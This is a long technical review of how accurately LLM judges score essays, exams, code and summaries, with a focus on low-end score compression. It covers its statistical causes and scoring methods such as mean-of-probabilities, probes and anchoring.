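In an essay study published in August 2026, Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting any scores. On the Brazilian essays, 11 of the 12 judges were harsher than the human reference. The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale, although all 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores.

The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the scoring there may have been unusually generous. That would make the judges look harsher but would not affect how far apart they are. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters. On each set, the two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the averages of the 11 judges tested spanned 15% to 33% of it. Every judge was harsher than the human raters on every set.

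Severity can also change when a provider updates a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than the original Nova Lite. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the original Nova Lite's scores.

Judges that score too low overall can still score the weakest work too high. On average, the 12 judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Random errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern, so Sunkavalli checked for it in the English essays by ranking them on one rater's scores and measuring the judges' errors against the other's. Compression remained on two of the four sets and was absent on a third. On the fourth, a set of long narrative essays, the judges scored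 weaker essays more harshly than stronger ones.

### Weak against strong, and weak against weaker

A harsh judge can also make the gap between weak and strong work look too wide. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* reports that a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored raw decompiled code much further below the cleaned-up version than a human rater did. On a scale from 1 to 5 for overall usefulness, the human gave the raw code an average of 3.00 and the cleaned-up code 4.25, while the judge gave them 1.30 and 4.75.

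The human rater was a volunteer with no experience of reverse engineering, and when they rated four of the pairs a second time, they gave the same score only 25% of the time. The human and the judge also seem to have weighed the code's qualities differently, with the human perhaps giving more weight to sound structure and the judge to missing names and comments. The human rated the structure of the raw code at 3.65 and the judge at 3.15, and both rated its names and comments much lower. But the human's overall score for raw code was above the average of these three ratings, while the judge's was below it.

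The judge clearly separated raw code from cleaned-up code, but its scores contain almost no information about which raw samples were worse than others. If the judge used whole numbers, the raw samples' average of 1.30 means that at least 14 of the 20 received the lowest possible score.

The same problem affects studies that report how often an evaluator agrees with experts. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared models' work with work by experts in the field (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). An automated grader trained to make the same comparisons agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while the human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

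An average like this combines easy and hard comparisons. When a model is much less capable than the professional, its work is usually plainly worse, and almost any grader will choose correctly. Agreement should fall as models improve and their work gets closer in quality to the professional's. A grader that severely compresses quality differences can therefore still show high agreement on a weak model's work. The judge in the earlier example, with a slope of 0.3, did little better than a coin toss on outputs one point apart, but it would correctly order outputs five points apart about 86% of the time.

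To show whether a grader can tell weak work from weaker work, a study has to compare weak outputs with each other. Comparing them with an expert's work mostly shows that the grader recognizes the weak outputs as worse.

### Prompts, reference solutions and exams

Differences in setup could explain much of the variation between studies. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied the setup while grading two computer-science exams. In each exam, two people had marked every student's work. The computer-vision exam had 570 students and a 35-point scale, and the machine-learning exam had 1,038 students and a scale of about 65 points.

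With a neutral prompt, 15 of 17 open-weight models graded the machine-learning exam too generously. The same models had no such general tendency on the computer-vision exam, where the most generous model's grades were less than 2 points too high. The researchers then told the models to grade harshly, with instructions such as "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." On the computer-vision exam, all 17 models became less accurate, and three gave nearly every student 0. On the machine-learning exam, seven became more accurate, because the added severity offset their generosity.

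With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a lenient prompt reduced the average error on the computer-vision exam from 4.7 points to 2.7, because the model had been too strict. On the machine-learning exam, the lenient prompt raised the average error from 4.3 points to 8.3, and almost all of that error came from marks that were too high.

Reference solutions made grading stricter in some cases. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite was 1.8 points too harsh on the computer-vision exam when it had the reference solution and 3.3 points too generous without it. A reference gives the model something to check each step against, but it may lead the model to penalize valid work that looks different. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was more than 7 points too harsh with the reference, and its average error fell from 7.5 points to 3.1 without the reference.

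These results help explain why weak work was scored so differently in the physics and biology studies than in the essay studies. A marking scheme that lists required steps defines what a score of 0 means, whereas an essay rubric usually leaves more to the marker's impression. But a clear definition is not enough, since the model also has to recognize the faults and deduct marks for them. The early physics markers had a detailed scheme and still gave worthless solutions very high marks, and GPT-5 seldom gave a 0 to clock drawings that deserved one, even though its prompt described a 0.

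Gemini 3 Flash, the best grader that Habibullah and colleagues tested on the computer-vision exam, was neither generous nor harsh overall. Its marks differed by an average of 1.6 points from the mean of the two human marks, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.6. Most of its error was on low-scoring work, where the human markers also disagreed more.

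## How much of the effect comes from the statistics

In that exam study, the human markers disagreed most about the low-scoring work, so part of Gemini's apparent error on that work may have been the markers' error. Even a sound evaluator's scores can look compressed if the sample varies too little, the human marks are noisy, or errors at the end of the scale can go in only one direction. When an output's quality is hard to judge, scoring it near the average also makes the evaluator's errors smaller. These effects usually act on both ends of the scale, so they produce the appearance of central tendency more easily than that of low-end compression, but under some conditions they act mainly on weak work.

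### Narrow samples

Range restriction was misleading people long before AI evaluators existed. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the students who got in. Those data leave out the applicants whom the exam correctly rejected.

Let r be the correlation over the full range of quality, and let u be the standard deviation of quality in the sample divided by the standard deviation over the full range. The correlation in the sample is then

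r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

When the spread of the work is halved (u = 0.5), a correlation of r = 0.8 falls to about r' = 0.55, a drop of almost a third, even though the evaluator grades exactly as before.

Testing programs such as the SAT use the reverse of this formula, Thorndike's correction, to estimate r from r'. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* that the correction assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter all along it. An evaluator that compresses only the low end violates the straight-line assumption, so the correction cannot show whether an evaluator compresses scores this way.

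*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which draws on Japan's national school tests, reports a possible case at the low end. GPT-4o graded the tested models' open-ended answers in Japanese, and across models its grades had a near-zero correlation with those of two human raters. The researchers attribute this partly to the narrow range of scores, since the human raters put the models' accuracy near 25%. But there were only four such questions, too few to say much about GPT-4o as a grader.

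A wide sample can also inflate a correlation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had humans rate 300 of 2,500 samples of model behavior, with the 300 chosen to cover a wide range of judge scores. The correlation between humans and judges on guardedness was 0.78 when both rated those 300, and 0.63 when the judges' scores came from all 2,500. Using the same samples for both probably accounts for some of the difference, but the wider range also raises the correlation, according to the paper.

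The calibration slope is safer than the correlation because selecting outputs by their human marks does not change it on average, although selecting them by AI score does. Suppose human and AI scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, which gives a slope of 0.8. If a developer selects outputs by AI score in a way that halves the spread of those scores, the slope falls to 0.38. A developer who collects the outputs with the lowest AI scores and then asks people to mark them will therefore find compression caused mostly by the selection.

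Without human marks, the same scores can look compressed or stretched. Gemini gave 246 papers from leading journals an average score of 8.3 out of 10, and the lowest score was 6.0. Li and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they worked out what these scores would imply under different assumptions. If the average paper deserved a 9 and the worst a 5, Gemini shrank a gap of 4 points to 2.3. If they deserved an 8 and a 7, Gemini stretched a gap of 1 point to 2.3. Both pairs are within the ranges that Li and colleagues considered reasonable.

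### Noisy human marks

Some of the essays that a human marked 50 deserved 50, some deserved more but were unlucky, and some deserved less but were lucky. If the average mark is 60, more essays deserve a little over 50 than a little under it, so the unlucky ones outnumber the lucky ones. The essays marked 50 are therefore better, on average, than their mark, an effect called regression to the mean.

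Its size depends on the reliability of the marks, the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. With a reliability of 0.7 and a mean of 60, the expected true mark is

60 + 0.7 × (50 − 60) = 53

A perfect evaluator would give essays marked 50 an average of 53, which would look 3 points too generous, and essays marked 70 an average of 67, which would look 3 points too harsh. Its calibration slope would be 0.7, the same as the reliability.

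Sorting the same essays by AI score instead of human mark can reverse the pattern of errors. If the AI scores are noisy too, the essays that the AI scored lowest will have human marks that are higher on average than their AI scores, so the AI will seem too harsh on weak work.

Noise of this size would explain some of the compression in the Cambridge-led study but not most of it. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for this would raise the slopes from 0.25–0.30 to 0.36–0.43. For noise to explain all of the compression, the reliability would have to be 0.3 or less, which the study cannot directly rule out because each assignment had only one final mark.

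Human ratings can be too unreliable for even a perfect judge to match closely. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares LLM judges with workers' ratings of AI in different occupations. When the researchers split the raters into two random halves and averaged each half's ratings by occupation, the median correlation between the two sets of averages was only 0.049. That implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full averages, so even an error-free judge could not expect a correlation with them above √0.093, or about 0.30. For broader families of occupations, the reliability was 0.73. The researchers caution that the 0.093 reflects differences between the tasks in an occupation as well as disagreement between raters.

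Sunkavalli's check on the English essays avoids the problem by using one rater's scores to sort the essays and another's to measure the judges' errors. Compression remained on two of the four sets. This is the best evidence so far that the effect can be real, though it also suggests that the effect is not universal.

Noise in the human marks flattens the slope equally at both ends of the scale if the marks are equally reliable throughout. If human markers disagree more about weak work, as they did in the computer-vision exam, even a perfect evaluator's slope will be flatter at the low end.

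A group of similar weak outputs has the same effect. Suppose the human marks have a variance of 100 across all outputs, of which 70 is real quality and 30 is noise. If the standard deviation of quality is half as large among a weak model's outputs, the real variance falls to 17.5 while the noise stays at 30. A perfect evaluator's slope within that group is then 17.5 / 47.5, or 0.37, instead of 0.7. If a strong model's outputs vary more, comparing the two groups will produce convincing but false evidence of low-end compression.

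Noise in the human marks cannot raise the slope of AI marks against human marks above 1, but some studies find slopes above 1. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), the slope was 1.59 for Claude and 1.42 for Gemini. The models gave most students lower marks than the human grader did, but they spread the students further apart. The human grader may have compressed the scale, and the paper raises the possibility that human graders missed legitimate errors.

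### The ends of the scale

An output that deserves the lowest possible score can only be scored correctly or too high. A hypothetical grader has impressions that are right on average, but with random errors that have a standard deviation of one point. It rounds each impression to a whole number from 0 to 5, so anything below the scale becomes a 0 and anything above it becomes a 5.

| Deserved score | Average score given | Increase from the previous level |
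|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 4.62 | 0.69 |

The grader has no bias, but its local slope is about 0.7 at each end of the scale and almost 1 in the middle. If many outputs deserve the lowest score and few deserve the highest, a study's data will mainly show the compression at the bottom.

This grader would still score most of the worst work correctly. Half of its impressions of a worthless output fall at or below 0 and become a 0, as do those slightly above 0. In the clock-drawing study, GPT-5 gave a 0 to only 35% of the drawings that humans scored 0, and a 5 to only 22% of those they scored 5. An unbiased grader should reach at least 50% for both. After the researchers added scored examples to the prompt, GPT-5 reached 52% at the top, where the end of the scale might now explain all of the remaining error.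 At the bottom it reached 41%, which is still below 50%, though the gap could be due to chance.

Errors in the human scores weaken this argument. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* drew its balanced sample from a test set of roughly 12,700 drawings, of which only 97 had a score of 0. If human raters had mistakenly given a 0 to 0.2% of the other drawings, those errors would account for about 25 of the 97. The minimum expected from an unbiased grader would then fall to about 36 correct zeros, half of the remaining 72, which is close to the 34 that GPT-5 gave. Balancing the sample by human score gives such rare errors much more weight than they would have in ordinary use.

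The trained vision models are a partial control, because their scores have the same floor and ceiling. The best vision transformer made errors toward the center about three-quarters as often as GPT-5 did, although it showed no general tendency to avoid extreme scores.

But the transformer had trained on scores from the same survey. If the raters had habits that the written descriptions do not mention, such as giving a 0 to any drawing without numbers, the transformer could learn them and GPT-5 could not. The transformer was also more accurate overall than GPT-5. A second transformer, which predicted a continuous score, would have been a fairer comparison because its average error was 0.65 points, close to GPT-5's 0.67. The researchers report their tests of slope and error direction only for the first transformer.

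### Staying near the average on purpose

The effects described so far either make an evaluator's scores look more compressed than they are or compress them by cutting off errors. An evaluator can also be right to compress its scores.

Suppose that quality q has mean m and variance V. The evaluator cannot see q, only an impression s, which equals q plus random error with variance N. If it gives a score a, its expected squared error is

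E[(a − q)² | s] = (a − E[q | s])² + Var(q | s)

The second term does not depend on a. The first is smallest, at zero, when a equals E[q | s], the average quality of all the work that would give the same impression. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) relies on the same result to estimate a model's performance from a small number of trials. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the best score is

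a = m + k(s − m), where k = V / (V + N)

The evaluator moves every impression toward the mean, and further when its impressions are less reliable, which statisticians call shrinkage. Averaged over the random errors, work of quality q gets a score of m + k(q − m), where m is the mean and k is the shrinkage factor, so the slope from quality to score is k.

If m = 60 and k = 0.5, work that deserves 40 gets 50 on average, but the work that gets exactly 50 also deserves 50 on average. Although all of that work gave an impression of 40, for every piece that really deserved 40 there is about one that deserved 60 and looked worse than it was. The scores are therefore calibrated, in the sense that work with a given score deserves that score on average. They are also compressed, with a slope of 0.5, so a 10-point difference in what two pieces deserve produces an average difference of only 5 points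 in their scores.

Shrinkage multiplies the slope and the noise by the same k, so it does not harm discrimination. Poor discrimination comes from errors in the evaluator's impressions, which would be there with or without shrinkage.

A calibrated evaluator should compress its scores until their standard deviation, divided by that of the human marks, equals the correlation between the two. OpRaise gives a compression score for each model at each university, where 1.0 means that the AI marks are as spread out as the human ones. The scores run from 0.47, for Gemini at Cambridge, to 0.82, for Claude at Nottingham. No model's rank correlation with the human marks was above 0.67 at any of the three universities. If the compression score is a ratio of standard deviations, Claude's marks at Nottingham were too spread out for their correlation with the human marks, and more compression would have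 made them more accurate.

The prompts may also have encouraged shrinkage, because they described the usual distribution of marks. A marker given that distribution can reduce its error by guessing near the middle when an essay's quality is unclear.

It is hard to establish whether language models shrink their scores for this reason. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on simple estimation tasks, such as judging the ratio of two line lengths. Llama-4 Maverick's estimates moved toward the middle of the range, as people's do in similar experiments. This alone is weak evidence for the statistical explanation, because a model with a fixed bias toward the middle would produce the same pattern.

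Ma and colleagues therefore varied how reliable each model's input was, for instance by blurring the images, and checked whether the model then relied more on the typical value. More accurate models generally adapted better, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as an exception. The researchers also showed each model its earlier trials, which indicated the usual range, whereas most AI graders see one output at a time and have to rely on expectations they already have. A similar test for graders could hide half of each essay and check whether the scores move toward the average.

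Rational shrinkage produces low-end compression if the evaluator is less certain about weak work than about strong work, because its k and the slope are then both smaller at the bottom of the scale.

### Accuracy at three universities

The Cambridge-led study found large differences between universities. These are the results for the three models combined:

| University | Type of work | Correct grade band | Average difference in marks | Rank correlation |
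|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Invigilated exams | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | Exams and coursework | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | Coursework | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers suspect the range of grades explains the differences in accuracy. The human marks were least spread out at Cambridge and most spread out at Manchester Metropolitan.

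That could well explain how often the AI gave the correct grade band, since middling marks are right more often when most essays are in the same one or two bands. Cambridge's 63% may therefore depend more on how its students' marks were distributed than on the AI's skill.

Range restriction would produce the opposite pattern in the rank correlations. It lowers the correlation where marks are bunched, so Cambridge, which had the narrowest spread, should have had the lowest correlation, but it had 0.65. Manchester Metropolitan had 0.36, and applying the formula roughly to that figure gives only 0.19 for a sample with half the spread. Noise in the human marks does not explain the pattern either, if markers are equally consistent everywhere, because the same amount of noise lowers the correlation less where real quality varies more.

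Range restriction cannot explain why the weakest agreement in the study came from Manchester Metropolitan, which supplied 456 of the 761 assignments and nearly all of the failing and near-failing work. The models may be worse at judging coursework than exam answers, or the human marks may have been less consistent there. The data cannot separate these explanations, because the type of work differed between the universities along with the spread of marks, and each assignment had only one final mark.

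### A design that would isolate the effect

A study of low-end compression needs similar numbers of outputs at each level of quality, and it should not use the same human marks to choose the outputs and to judge the evaluator. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) met the first requirement by sampling 4,000 query-passage pairs from search results, split equally among four levels of relevance. Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled too many irrelevant passages as partly relevant, but did not seem to inflate the top level. This resembles low-end compression, but the study used the same human labels to choose the sample and to judge Gemini, so labeling errors and the floor of the scale could both have contributed.

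Several people also need to mark each output independently. If a single mark has a reliability of 0.7, the average of four has a reliability of about 0.90, and a perfect evaluator's slope rises with it. Researchers can then use some of the marks to select the sample and the rest to measure the errors.

Collecting more ratings removes random error but not a difference in standards. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two human panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, although both panels' average ratings were reliable. A study that used only the crowdworkers would have found almost no relationship between the judge's scores and the human ratings, and nothing in its statistics would have indicated that the choice of raters was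 responsible.

The last step is to compare the evaluator's performance on weak and strong outputs that are equally far apart in quality. Data from Balog and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. They made a nearly ideal ranking of search results from human labels, then damaged it by swapping good results near the top with bad ones near the bottom. In the 2019 data, the quality score based on human labels fell by 0.09 from the best ranking to a moderately damaged one, and by another 0.09 from there to the worst. When the score was calculated from Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels instead, these drops were 0.03 and 0.05. In the 2020 data, the drops were 0.11 and 0.09 with human labels, and 0.05 and 0.03 with Gemini's. Gemini compressed every gap, but not consistently more at the lower end. Even the worst of these rankings was much better than an ordinary keyword search, so the comparison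 does not cover truly weak work.

For individual outputs, the test would count how often the evaluator prefers the better of two outputs whose averaged human marks differ by one point. The example evaluator from earlier, with a slope of 0.5 among weak outputs and 1 among strong ones, orders 64% of the weak pairs and 76% of the strong pairs correctly. A study would need about 220 separate pairs at each end of the scale to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Cambridge and Nottingham together supplied nine assignments with marks below 50, which is too few for this test.

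Counting correctly ordered pairs also shows whether stretching the scores could recover the lost differences. If the evaluator misorders pairs of weak outputs more often than pairs of strong ones, its scores contain less information about the weak outputs, and rescaling can't restore it.

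## How a judge's assessment becomes a number

Two weak outputs can get the same score because the judge can't tell them apart, or because the difference disappears when the judge produces a number. An LLM judge assigns a probability to every score it could write, but the software running it usually keeps one score and discards the probabilities.

### From the internal state to a score

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. As it reads the rubric and the output, it builds an internal state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. When the next token should be the score, the model converts this state into a value z for each possible token. On a scale from 1 to 5, ignoring all tokens that are not scores, the probability of score k is

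p(k) = e^z(k) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + e^z(3) + e^z(4) + e^z(5))

The software then picks one score, either the most likely one, called the mode, or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. Random drawing is one reason the same judge can give the same output different scores on different runs.

Suppose a judge grades a poor answer that deserves a 2 and a terrible one that deserves a 1:

| Answer | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Mode | Mean |
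|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5% | 25% | 50% | 20% | 0% | 3 | 2.85 |
| Terrible | 30% | 25% | 40% | 5% | 0% | 3 | 2.20 |

The mode is 3 for both answers, although the judge's probability for a score of 1 is six times as high for the terrible answer as for the poor one. The mean weights each score by its probability and ranks the two answers correctly. For the terrible answer, it is 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.20. If the software draws one score for each answer according to these probabilities, the poor answer scores higher 54% of the time, the two tie 29% of the time, and the terrible answer scores higher 17% of the time.

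The means are in the right order, but both are too high, and the gap between them is only 0.65 points when it should be 1. At the very bottom of the scale, the mean can even be less accurate than the mode, because it can't equal 1 unless the judge is certain. If the judge assigns 80% probability to a score of 1 and 10% each to 2 and 3, the mode is 1 and the mean is 1.3.

### How much the mode throws away

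*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods using four judges and two collections of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded answers one at a time from 1 to 9, without writing an explanation, accuracy was 84.0% with the mode and 88.0% with the mean, counting a tie as half right. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.2% and 79.3%.

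Ties account for nearly all of this gain. The mode gave both answers the same score in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's. In those pairs, the mean was higher for the better answer about 70% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often than before, in 20% of pairs, while its means, rounded to whole numbers, tied in only 3%. Landesberg reported that GPT-5 used about 20 of the 101 scores available to it. The cause may be similar, with the judge's written scores clustering on a few numbers even when the probabilities behind them differ.

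Low scores are informative even when the judge gives them little probability. One method in the study gives an answer a low score if the judge assigns even a 1% probability to one. With Llama-3.1-8B on one of the two collections, this method was 79.2% accurate, compared with 71.9% for the mode and 81.5% for the mean.

Many developers ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score. This tends to narrow the distribution of scores, because the judge settles on a verdict in the explanation and then scores to match. For GPT-4o, a brief explanation cut the standard deviation of the score from about 10% of the scale to 4%. With the mean as the score, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without one, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. These are older models writing short explanations, so the result may not hold for newer ones that reason at length. An explanation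 can also help a judge find faults that it would otherwise miss and that no way of reading the probabilities could recover.

### Ratings without a reference answer

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* shows how common ties are when a judge scores answers one at a time. The researchers used 5,000 prompts, each with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. Twelve judges scored every answer separately.

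On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two answers in 42.5%, and put them in the wrong order in 7.4%. When it gave the two answers different scores, it agreed with GPT-4 about 87% of the time. A 1–10 scale cut its ties to 27.1% and raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 61.2%, but the share in the wrong order also rose, to 11.7%. The weakest judge on this measure, InternLM2.5 20B, tied on 69% of pairs on the 1–5 scale.

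The scores clustered near the top of the scale. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained as a judge, gave even the rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10. The researchers attribute this to most answers looking strong in isolation. Many may also have been strong, since a rejected answer only has to be worse than its rival. These scores show compression among answers the judges considered good, but they provide little evidence of how the judges would separate a poor answer from a terrible one.

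The researchers then tried three ways of scoring answers from the model's internal signals. The first is the mean described above. The second asks the judge whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The third uses a probe, a simple model trained to predict quality from the judge's internal state. The table gives average accuracy on ten collections of answer pairs, with ties in the written scores broken at random:

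| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Mean | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |

Using the mean improved three of these judges by 4 to 6 points but made Qwen3 14B much worse. Qwen's probabilities for the number tokens evidently reflected quality poorly, but its internal state reflected it better, since the probe reached 78%. The probe had the advantage of training on labeled pairs, which the other methods did not need.

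The mean lost its advantage when the researchers measured correlation with known ratings instead. Llama's average correlation with those ratings was 0.61 using written scores and 0.60 using the mean. Breaking a tie between two similar answers matters a great deal when choosing between them, but it barely affects a correlation across the whole range of quality.

The study has no separate test of weak outputs. Its closest substitute is a set of about 61,000 answers that had all lost a comparison. The mean did no better than written scores there either, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.76 for Llama and 0.79 and 0.81 for Selene-1. But these answers averaged 3.32 out of 5, so many of them were decent.

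### What the internal state contains

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for information that a judge encodes but its scores omit. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, two open-weight models of about 27 billion parameters each, score 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. For each summary, they recorded the judge's internal state just before it gave the score, then used a sparse autoencoder to break that state into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept the few dozen features that were most active on either good or bad summaries, trained probes on 1,280 summaries that experts had rated, and tested them on the other 320.

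A probe has an unfair advantage over the judge because it learns how these particular experts use the scale. To give the judge's output the same advantage, Haldar and colleagues trained a second model to predict the expert ratings from the five score probabilities. The table shows agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and negative numbers are worse than chance. The stated score is the mean rounded to a whole number.

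| Judge and criterion | Stated score | Refitted probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: coherence | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3: consistency | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3: fluency | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3: relevance | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5: coherence | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5: consistency | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3.5: fluency | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
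| Qwen 3.5: relevance | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The probes beat the stated scores in seven of the eight cases, although both relevance gains are small enough to be due to chance. The gap is largest for fluency, but refitting the probabilities to correct for the judges' severity closes most of it. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, and Gemma agreed with the experts on only 13% of the summaries. The judges may have applied the rubric more literally than the experts did, since it penalizes capitalization errors and the summaries are entirely in lowercase.

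The coherence results are better evidence that information gets lost. Refitting did not help there, yet the probes reached 0.68 for both judges. The internal state apparently contained information about coherence that did not reach the score probabilities, so no way of reading those probabilities, including taking their mean, could have recovered it.

A probe could partly be recognizing which system wrote a summary instead of judging its quality, because summaries from the same sixteen systems appear in both the training and test data. Which system wrote a summary explains up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the main explanation for the probes' performance, because the probes did best with features chosen for the specific criterion. A probe also shows only that information is present in the judge, not that the judge uses it when scoring.

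This study does not test weak outputs separately either. It reports that more features responded to bad summaries than to good ones in seven of the eight cases. For consistency, Gemma had 66 features that responded to bad summaries and 21 that responded to good ones. But about 90% of the summaries in the training data were consistent, which makes features for inconsistency easier to detect statistically, so the imbalance is weak evidence that judges detect flaws without lowering their scores. On coherence, where good and bad summaries were about equally common, Gemma's split was nearly even and Qwen had more features for good summaries. About half of the summaries scored 3 or lower for coherence, so the same data could be used to test whether the probes also beat the stated scores among weak summaries alone.

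### The numbers on the scale

A judge's scores also depend on which numbers the scale uses. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models grade the coherence of the same set of summaries on four five-point scales that differed only in their numbering. These are the rank correlations with human ratings:

| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
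| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Some models favor a particular digit wherever it falls on the scale. The smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned toward 2 both on the 0–4 scale, where it is the middle score, and on the 2–6 scale, where it is the lowest. The same preference would look like central tendency on the first scale and severity on the second. Llama models leaned toward 4 on the 2–6 scale.

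Models from the same family share these biases, so Fujinuma subtracted a small model's log probability for each number from a larger model's. The adjusted score is log p(large) − λ log p(small), where λ sets how much to subtract. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's average correlation across the four scales from 0.39 to 0.44, which suggests that part of the distortion does not come from the summaries. The bias toward 2 weakened as the Qwen models got larger. The largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, so much larger judges may be less affected.

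In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The average human and average model scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale, with a coefficient of 0.853, against 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10. All raters could use fractions, so the 0–5 scale had a narrower range but did not force coarser ratings.

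The study is a weak reason to prefer 0–5 everywhere. The gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is small for a sample of 150 items, and the best scale varied with the task. It was 0–10 for open-ended chat answers and 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The students also agreed with each other least on the 0–10 scale, which may partly explain its poor result. The study measures agreement over all items together, so it does not show which scale best separates weak ones.

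The order in which a rubric describes the scores also affects the result. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), listing the descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark and 46% of those from the small model Qwen3-8B. Correlations with human scores barely changed, and most of the changed scores differed by only one point. Many answers are evidently so close to the boundary between two scores that a trivial change can move them across it.

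### Anchoring

For weak work, anchoring could either restore differences in score or erase them.

Scored examples reduced the compression in the clock-drawing study. But when Li, Dou and colleagues added one example of a 4-point answer to a prompt for grading a financial assistant, the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

That experience led them to test reference answers with a score attached. Two benchmarks already had full-mark reference answers, so they wrote others worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and showed the judge one reference at a time. When the reference was worth 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the graded answer a similar score. A 3-point reference could therefore raise the scores of both poor and terrible answers and bring them closer together. The full-mark reference did not pull scores toward 5, and it gave the best or nearly the best agreement with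 human ratings. A judge may treat a perfect answer as a standard and a mediocre one as a sample of what to expect, but the study did not test why the references had different effects.

The effect of other outputs in the same prompt is harder to study, and the physics study could not isolate it. *PenGPT* (2026), which describes a model that generates handwriting and sketches, gives a rough limit on the size of this effect. Claude rated 12,704 drawings in groups of eight, once with drawings from the same source and once with drawings from all sources. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of about 0.8, so changing the other drawings in the group left most of the ranking intact. Ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the remaining disagreement.

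A score from an earlier round can also stay in the prompt, for instance when a system asks a model to revise its work until a judge approves it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave eight judges 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt described the text as a revision and included a made-up previous score, chosen at random below 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with this prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and Llama-3.3-70B's by only 0.03. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

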